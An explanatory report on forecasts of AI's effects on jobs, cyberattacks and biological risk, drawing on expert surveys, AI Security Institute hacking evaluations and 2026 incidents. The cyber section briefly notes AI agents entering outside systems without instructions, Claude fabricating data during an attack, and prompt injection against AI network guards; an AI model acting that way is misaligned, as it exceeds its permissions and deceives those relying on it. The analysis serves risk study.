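People have taken up AI quickly but very unevenly. By the middle of 2025, 46% of workers in the United States were using it, up from 30% the previous December, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that the technology has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Reported use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Across countries, it ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to less than a tenth in many poorer economies.

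Many of those workers probably use it only a little. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American working hours in 2024. People who measure adoption by hours will expect only small effects on employment by now, so they will find an absence of effects much less reassuring than people who go by the 46% and expect large ones.

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI became widespread. They found limited effects on older workers and in less exposed occupations.

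A relative fall of 13% can partly reflect faster growth elsewhere and firms that stop hiring beginners, so it doesn't mean that 13% of young workers in those occupations lost their jobs. Karger and colleagues note that wages in the exposed occupations rose as employment fell, which would make sense if firms now rely on fewer, more experienced people. Task-based research also predicts this pattern when AI takes over the beginner's part of a job.

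Danish data cast doubt on whether AI is the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the firms that used it should have cut back more. Something else that affected the same occupations, such as weaker demand, may explain part of the decline. AI could still have reduced hiring indirectly, since a firm might delay hiring because it expects to use AI later, or lose business to a rival that already uses it.

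Studies of whole economies have found little disruption. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found that the share of US workers in occupations at each level of exposure to AI had stayed broadly stable. A 2026 study by Davis found that US employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages in those sectors had not fallen.

Bengio and colleagues describe sharper effects in narrower markets:

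- On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.
- Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.
- British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

A sceptic can point out that these are small parts of the labour market and that some workers gained. Someone who shares Amodei's worry can reply that he expected disruption to start with entry-level office work. Chen suggests why national figures might miss such disruption. Firms can reduce labour by dismissing people, holding down pay or leaving posts unfilled. He expects unfilled posts to come first, and these are the hardest to detect because they produce no unemployment claims.

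The evidence so far fits both readings. It is strong evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the time of these studies, but much weaker evidence against a large effect by 2030, since firms were still using AI for a small part of their work and the models have kept improving. Bengio and colleagues also warn that most studies measure exposure because they lack good data on which firms use AI and for what, and that researchers have paid less attention to the jobs AI creates.

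Experts expect AI to transform many occupations by speeding up job turnover and changing which skills employers want, but they disagree about how much and how soon.

### What economists forecast for slow and rapid progress

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under several assumptions about AI, to separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

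Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take the survey, and about 3% completed it. The economists who completed it were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region. This changed the long-range employment forecasts more than the growth forecasts but left them within the margin of uncertainty.

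Respondents forecast the American economy both without assumptions about AI progress and under three scenarios for how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. The scenarios specify what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, but not whether anyone uses it.

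On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth up to 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. When they didn't assume a particular scenario, it was 2.5%, just above the recent average of 2.4%. In the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, well below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

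| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2030, slow | 2030, rapid | 2050, slow | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $83,046 | $87,000 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

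The economists expected unemployment to change little, even if machines outperform people at most tasks. But the official rate counts only people who are looking for work, and the economists expected many to stop looking. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall to 55% by 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with 59.2% with slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, roughly 10 million people, to AI.

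This brings the economists closer to Amodei than their unemployment forecast suggests. Suppose everyone who leaves the labour force because of rapid progress would still like a job. In 2030 those people are 2.2% of adults, and the officially unemployed are 6% of 59.3%, or about 3.6%. Together they make up

(2.2 + 3.6) ÷ 61.5 ≈ 9%

of the labour force that would have existed with slow progress. The same sum for 2050 gives about 13%, which is inside Amodei's range but twenty years later than he warned. It is an upper figure, since some of these people would have retired early or chosen to live on other income, and it combines medians from separate questions. It also applies only if progress is rapid, which the economists thought unlikely.

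Karger and colleagues grouped AI company staff with policy researchers, and this group was somewhat gloomier about employment. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected 8% unemployment and 54% of adults in the labour force by 2050. Their median growth forecast was 5.3%, compared with the economists' 3.5%. Even this group expected much less unemployment than Amodei had described, and much later.

The economists also disagreed with him about which jobs are at risk. They thought that with rapid progress, white-collar work would stay at about a fifth of the labour force, while blue-collar work would fall from 13% to 8% by 2050 and care and service work would grow. Superforecasters expected white-collar work to shrink to 16%. The rapid scenario includes robots that can assist in any home or factory, which may explain why the economists were so pessimistic about manual jobs. Their forecasts of how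 much each occupation would grow up to 2030 were unrelated to a standard measure of its exposure to AI.

Their written reasons mostly concern adoption. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars. In line with this, they forecast that AI would assist 10% of working hours in 2030 and 40% in 2050, or 24% and 62% if progress is rapid.

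**How likely is a much larger shock?** The medians leave out the worst cases, so Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' full ranges of possible outcomes. With rapid progress, the pooled forecast gives about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force by 2050. Since the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, that route alone contributes

0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

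or about 2%, and the other scenarios would add something. Such a fall would remove more than a quarter of today's participation rate, although ageing would account for part of it.

A smaller shock could come sooner. The pooled forecast, which makes no assumption about AI, gives a 10% chance that labour-force participation will be below 56.9% by 2030. That would be a drop of nearly six percentage points, almost twice the drop at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The forecast covers drops from any cause, including recessions. It also retains all of the disagreement between forecasters, and Karger and colleagues warn that it may not be well calibrated, so these figures are rough. They are at least about jobs, whereas the Delphi panel's 11% estimate is for catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment, which could consist of financial losses alone.

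### Disagreement within the same scenario

Economists who were asked to assume the same progress in AI still gave very different forecasts. To measure this, Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. Two parts are each economist's uncertainty about what will happen in a given scenario and the disagreement among economists about it. The other two are uncertainty and disagreement about which scenario will occur.

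| Source of the spread | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

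Disagreement about the pace of AI contributes almost nothing, partly because the economists had fairly similar views on rapid progress. The middle half of them put its probability between 6.7% and 20%. A panel that included people who think rapid progress is nearly certain would show a larger effect.

Disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is might still contribute less to the spread in forecasts than disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario. If two people accepted the economists' median forecasts for 2050 in each scenario, but one gave rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%, their overall forecasts for labour-force participation would differ by at most 0.8 × 4.2, or about 3.4 percentage points. The variance figures imply that two economists picked at random typically differ by about 6 points when they assume the same scenario.

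Part of that 6 points may reflect unstated disagreement about AI. The scenarios combine office work, science and robotics, so two economists could both assume rapid progress but picture AI with different abilities. One might also imagine progress that only just qualifies as rapid, and the other progress far beyond that. Karger and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains much, because the written answers described broadly similar systems. Most of those who departed from the descriptions imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

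They also suspect that the survey may have pulled respondents' forecasts towards historical values. Economists entered their forecasts on a screen that showed charts of past data, and participation and growth have rarely moved outside a narrow range. Someone who believes that AI will break with that history would call this a bias, while most of the economists would probably say that the charts showed the best evidence available. No earlier technology could do most tasks better than people, so the historical data don't show what happens when machines can.

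## How likely are large-scale cyberattacks enabled by AI?

In May 2024, the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found "no substantial evidence yet" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated hacking in a way that would favour attackers over defenders. Models at the time could break into a highly insecure website by themselves, but they failed at multi-step attacks that required planning.

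AI systems can now complete long cyberattacks in tests, and criminals and spies use them in real attacks. It is still unclear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and whether it will lead to a disaster or just a growing number of thefts.

### How fast AI systems are getting better at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their progress with hacking tasks that take human experts up to twelve hours. A model's time horizon is how long an expert needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

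In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A horizon that doubles every *m* months grows in one year by a factor of

2^(12/m)

which is about 2.8 for 8 months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. At the February rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months, or nearly five doublings, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview only a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI does not know whether the two new models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

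The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, because there were only six of them and AISI had few human timings for them. But AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The overall direction is much less in doubt, since leaving out any single earlier model only changes the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

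AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of one such attack (Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

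These results quickly made experts' descriptions of AI's limits outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February, said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks because they lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors.

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement of what the model could do, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to use it to cause a disaster.

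### From a capable model to a damaging attack

The damage that AI-enabled attacks do in a year is roughly

number of attempts × share that succeed × average damage per success

Better AI can raise all three numbers, but each of them also depends on things that AISI's tests leave out.

An attacker first needs access to a capable model. Anthropic has offered Mythos only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. This keeps it from most criminals, but also from many defenders. The Swedish business site Realtid reports in *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* that European banks are in practice outside the programme. Criminals can instead download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and no company can monitor how they use them. AISI warns that the capabilities companies now control may become more widely available over time.

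Real targets can also be harder than simulated ones. AISI's networks were small and had no defenders, and the AI system started with access to them. AISI acknowledges that its results don't show how the models would do against defended systems. However, attackers can choose their targets, so the weakest defences can matter more than the average. For example, a well-defended bank may share customer data with a small contractor that has much weaker security.

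The speed of repairs may matter even more. Suppose a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, and a typical customer takes 30 days to install the fix, so the customer is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the customer is exposed for 29 days. If AI also helps the customer install the fix within 10 days, the exposure falls to 9 days. The same improvement in attackers' abilities can therefore almost triple the exposure or leave it nearly unchanged, depending on how quickly customers install fixes.

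Most attackers also have no interest in causing a disaster. Thieves want money, spies want to stay unnoticed, and extortion gangs need victims who can still pay. Governments that could black out another country risk retaliation. If AI mainly helps these groups do more of what they already do, cybercrime could rise steeply while the chance of a catastrophe barely changes. That chance would rise more if AI gave the same abilities to the few people who want mass destruction, or if an attack spread further than intended.

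### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Security researchers call this question the offence-defence balance. It is hard to settle because attackers and defenders can use the same abilities. For example, a thief could use an AI system to find a flaw in a program, and so could the company that wrote the program.

The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years, according to a Mediafax report on an article in WIRED. He argues that automated tools can speed up the search for flaws, while defences need time to adapt. Someone who agrees with him could expect serious attacks by 2030 and still think computers will be safer in 2050 than today.

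*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes a similar prediction with less confidence. It describes defenders who already struggle to fix their systems and detect intruders, but allows that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run. It adds that an attacker can trick an AI system that guards a network by planting malicious instructions in the material it reads, and that AI can write a convincing but false report of a software flaw in seconds, which human experts may then need hours or days to check. A flood of such reports wears out the people responsible for fixing real flaws.

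Others expect AI agents to help attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites 2025 work by Potter and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues that suggests this. One reason is that current defensive tools look for flaws but are poor at predicting how an attacker would exploit them. Another is that an AI agent can hack effectively without being an expert. The paper proposes that defenders build attacking AI and use it on their own systems first. If that would work, the attackers' advantage depends on what defenders do and is not inherent in the technology.

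Bengio and colleagues also think the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards. A hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI security tool is reliable before installing it, and there is no standard way to provide that assurance, while attackers don't need it. Restrictions on AI are also hard to aim only at attackers, because a model that refuses all questions about hacking is less useful to the people who protect networks.

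There is good reason to expect defenders to gain eventually, because software companies can examine and test their own code before release, and no attacker can exploit a flaw they remove at that stage. But this only helps people who use the new version. Many factories and hospitals run old equipment that they can't easily update, and attackers could use AI to find flaws in it for years after large technology companies have made their products much safer.

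The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree less about the next few years than about the long run. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, and its partners also see attackers' abilities advancing faster than defences and regulation, according to Financial Express' *AI gives hackers ‘machine speed’ attack capability, faster than banks can respond*. Near-term forecasts depend mainly on how long attackers' "temporary" advantage would last. One year may leave little time for a large attack, while five years would cover the whole period that the Delphi panel considered.

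### What experts expect cybercrime to cost

Neither LEAP nor the Delphi study gives a separate probability for a large cyberattack enabled by AI. For the nearest forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to predict the losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans and others would report to the FBI. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

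| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| If losses kept growing as in 2022–2025 | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The last row is a simple extrapolation, not one of the panel's forecasts. Losses roughly doubled in the three years to 2025, and at that rate they would double twice more by 2031.

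The experts' forecast for losses in 2031 is about 50% higher if they assume rapid AI progress, but it is still below what losses would be if the recent trend continued. Assuming rapid progress, they gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be $93 billion or more that year, so they thought the trend could continue but did not expect it to.

In the rapid scenario, losses grow by about a third a year up to 2028, faster than in recent years, and then by about 12% a year. This roughly fits a temporary advantage for attackers, but it could also mean that forecasters are reluctant to extend steep growth for six years, whatever the cause. Growth also slows in the slow scenario, from about 19% a year to 10%, which suggests that at least some of the slowdown has little to do with AI.

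Many panellists thought that deception would drive future losses, through faked voices and videos, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Those who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers, that defenders are at a structural disadvantage, and that old computer systems and human behaviour will remain easy to exploit.

These reasons mostly concern fraud. A con artist who uses a cloned voice to get someone to transfer their savings has committed cyber-enabled crime, but has not necessarily broken into a computer. Bengio and colleagues' section on cyberattacks excludes attacks that rely purely on tricking people. The FBI's figure could therefore rise sharply with little change in the risk of a cyberattack that cuts power or disables a hospital.

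The figure also excludes much of the damage that cyberattacks do. Victims may not know they have been robbed, or may prefer not to report it. Bengio and the interim contributors noted that institutions may be reluctant to disclose problems with AI-powered fraud. Stolen military plans have no obvious price, and a patient whose treatment is delayed because a hospital's computers are down may suffer harm that never appears as a financial loss.

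Defending against cyberattacks can also be disruptive. Daniele Tonella, the chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December 2026 that the bank turns systems off "at the first smell" of something wrong, because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours (PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026)). He also said that separating systems to slow attackers down could delay new features. If banks everywhere do the same, AI could cause major disruption even while reported thefts stay flat.

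The total can also overstate the effect of AI, because it includes crimes that didn't involve AI and rises when more victims report. The gap between the two scenarios is more informative. The experts expect reported losses in 2031 to be $24 billion higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. They were not asked about a world with no AI, so this gap is only part of the losses they think AI will add.

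### How attackers have used AI so far

By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI, but they could not tell whether it had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. They thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to get information or money. They judged its contribution to data theft and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) to be limited and probably less important than other causes. They added that some attackers would probably not have acted without AI.

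In one of the best-known cases, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in cyberattacks on about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. If the group was limited by human labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

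Some security specialists were unconvinced. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings or made up data, so the attackers had to check its work. The criticism mostly concerns how well the AI performed and how much outsiders can confirm, and gives little reason to doubt that hackers tried to use Claude in this way.

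A confirmed attack followed in July 2026, when hackers targeted government agencies in Taiwan. The country's digital ministry said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents, and that the agencies had dealt with the incident (CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the attackers compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The ministry did not publish those figures.

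Evidence from later in the year is easier to compare because several organisations investigated attacks that used the same tool, ARTEX, which uses AI models to automate parts of a break-in. Its developer built it to test network security and withdrew it in October 2026 after attackers misused it. According to the FBI, criminals and state-aligned hackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, healthcare providers and others.

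In early October, seven South Korean financial firms, including three of the largest banks, reported that attackers had taken information on more than 67,000 people. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted less protected systems, such as those used by contractors and loan agents. The stolen data included names, incomes and loan limits. The country's financial regulator found no sign that anyone could use the data directly to make payments, though criminals might use it to deceive the victims.

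Evidence that AI was used in the Korean attacks grew over several weeks. Investigators first found traces of ARTEX, an AI tool, on a server they believed the attackers had used. A government official then called its use "highly likely", though the authorities had not confirmed it (Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*). In November, the FBI listed the theft among the ARTEX campaigns (IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals*). This is good evidence that the attackers used ARTEX, but it doesn't show how much of the theft they could have managed without it.

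In a second campaign, in October, attackers broke into a backup service run by the software supplier ConnectWise and tried to use it to reach its customers. The FBI counted "attempted authentication against more than 2,250 downstream tenants", which are customers' separate online environments (Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026)). That number can mislead because, as IBTimes UK points out, it counts attempts, not confirmed breaches. However, some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which leaves defenders little time to react.

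The security company CrowdStrike described a third campaign, in which a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of them (iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). It told the news site CyberScoop that it estimated about 140 had been compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases (The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*, 2026).

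The two figures imply success rates of about 4.5% and 70%. If the higher one is right, AI allowed a single group to break into well over a hundred organisations within days. If few intrusions beyond the nine were real, most targets kept the attackers out, though the campaign was still unusually broad. Better evidence of how many intrusions succeeded would do more to settle the argument about defences than another count of attempted attacks.

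These campaigns also differ in how much AI seems to have helped. Vapor Panda has attacked governments since 2021, so AI probably helped it work faster and on more targets at once. CrowdStrike thinks an individual based in China likely carried out the Korean attacks. A lone attacker reaching seven financial firms in quick succession would be stronger evidence that AI lets one person do what once took a team, although an exceptionally skilled person might have managed it without AI.

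Vapor Panda ran the tool mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attackers did not need Mythos or Astra to run these campaigns, which weakens the case that access controls alone will contain the threat. But the campaigns are also a poor guide to what attackers could do with the most capable models.

In the most recent official case, the Canadian government disclosed at the end of November that hackers had stolen at least 125,000 files with military and commercial information from its export-control system, affecting about 4,600 people or organisations. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the hackers had used AI tools (Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government*). His statement shows that AI was involved, but not which parts of the attack it made possible.

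People still directed these operations. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking, iTnews reports. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep likewise said that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective for the attack on Taiwan. Both were talking about malicious attacks. AI developers' own agents also got into outside systems in 2026 without instructions to do so, which is a loss-of-control problem.

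### How close have attacks come to large scale?

None of these attacks comes near the thresholds in the two surveys, even LEAP's lower one of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Korean theft affected roughly 0.13% of the country's population and, as far as the regulator could tell, exposed nothing that would let thieves take money directly. The Canadian and Vapor Panda cases may do serious damage to national security that is hard to measure in dollars, but they did not shut down a country's essential services.

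Cyberattacks have also had physical effects. Pakistan's cyber emergency team pointed to attacks on supermarket refrigerators and freezers in Europe, but emphasised that nobody had confirmed the use of AI (UA.News' *NCERT warns banks and infrastructure operators about AI cyberattacks*).

A cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage would be unprecedented, whether or not AI caused it. NotPetya, often called the costliest cyberattack in history, was a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated that it did about $10 billion in damage. Forecasters who start from past attacks should therefore give a low probability to a single attack ten times as large, unless they think AI changes what is possible.

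AI-enabled cyberattacks could cause large-scale harm through shared suppliers. A thousand separate thefts of $1 million each cost $1 billion. One attack that stops payments at a thousand firms on the same day could cost far more, because the firms' customers and trading partners would have no alternatives. The ConnectWise attack matters despite its modest confirmed damage because it started from one company that many others relied on.

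Financial regulators are worried about this kind of failure. In July 2026, the European Central Bank told the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly to submit plans for dealing with cyber threats from advanced AI by the end of October. The same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe", Realtid reports. The rating reflects concern about what could happen and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

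The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence about which forecasters are right. LEAP's medians imply about a 16% chance of a harmful AI-driven event of any kind by 2031, or a little over 3% a year if the risk is spread evenly over five years. At that rate, any one year would pass without such an event about 97% of the time, compared with almost always if the five-year risk were 1%. A single quiet year therefore barely favours one forecast over the other, and attackers had been using ARTEX for only about four months when Canada disclosed its breach.

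## How likely are biological attacks enabled by AI?

Forecasters of cybercrime can start from recorded losses, but no biological attack enabled by AI has happened yet. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, successful biological attacks of any kind are extremely rare. Estimates therefore depend on surveys, tests of AI models and a few experiments with people.

In recent surveys the typical expert puts the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3% a year. Experts expect the risk to be several times higher if AI lets many more people make dangerous viruses, but they disagree about how close AI is to doing that.

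### From intent to an epidemic

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic has to work out a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the pathogen so that it infects people. The disease must then spread faster than health authorities can contain it. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

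An attacker has to get through every step, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year make a serious attempt. One in ten finds a workable plan, one in ten of those obtains the materials, one in twenty of those succeeds in the laboratory, and one in five of the resulting releases causes a large epidemic. The expected number of epidemics per year is

20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002

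or about a 0.2% chance each year. If AI makes good plans three times as common and doubles success in the laboratory, the risk rises sixfold to 1.2%. If suppliers then refuse nine out of ten of the dangerous orders they used to fill, it falls to 0.12%, lower than at the start. A safeguard can cancel the effect of AI even at a step where AI makes no difference.

Experts mostly agree that AI helps with planning. In April 2026, specialists who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times that several chatbots had given them detailed answers on turning pathogens into weapons (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

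The companies' reply is weaker than it sounds, because public information can still be hard to find and put together. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success. But a novice, unlike an expert such as Relman, may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

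AI might also change how many people attempt biological attacks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries about malicious people of average ability, who may be numerous and whose lack of skill has so far held them back. But AI could help contain an outbreak. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

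### What biosecurity experts forecast

The most detailed survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came out in July 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, affect biological risk. Of the experts, 27 had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. They came from top molecular biology laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity.

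The participants estimated how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also gave estimates under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
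| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. The experts gave the 0.4% and 1.5% figures for different scenarios, though people sometimes quote them together.

The 0.3% covers epidemics with any human cause, not only attacks that use AI. In a later survey, the institute defined this to include laboratory accidents. The risk from AI is closer to the difference between the rows, which is about one percentage point a year in the more dangerous scenarios. Over twenty-five years, a constant annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 7%, and a risk of 1.5% adds up to about 31%.

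GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result by another method. GovAI, a research centre for AI policy, modelled the stages of an attack by a lone terrorist and estimated that AI might raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Another version, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. Both versions describe a roughly sixfold increase and stress that the forecasts are highly uncertain.

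### AI passed the virology test early

The troubleshooting test in the survey is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers identify the most likely reason an experiment went wrong. Virologists wrote the questions and looked for problems whose answers are hard to find online. Most participants in the July 2025 study expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030, but the institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

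PhD virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. More recent models score between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Anyone who gave the median answers in the institute's study should have raised their estimate to about 1.5% after learning of o3's result, but a later survey suggests that forecasters did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the institute after the o3 result was public. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event now also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion.

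The surveys had partly different participants, and some may not have known about the test. Others may have expected new safeguards to offset the danger. People can also easily overestimate how much a future test score will matter, then find it less impressive once it arrives. If the participants did this, the 1.5% was too high, but if they were slow to take in the news, the 0.3% is too low. The surveys cannot show which happened, because nobody asked the same people the same question before and after they heard the result.

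### A trial with 153 novices

A model's high test score does not show that a beginner can use the model to do laboratory work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described research on biological risk from AI as young, often speculative and limited in its methods.

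In the summer of 2025, researchers at the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with biology (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what AI could contribute if safeguards failed.

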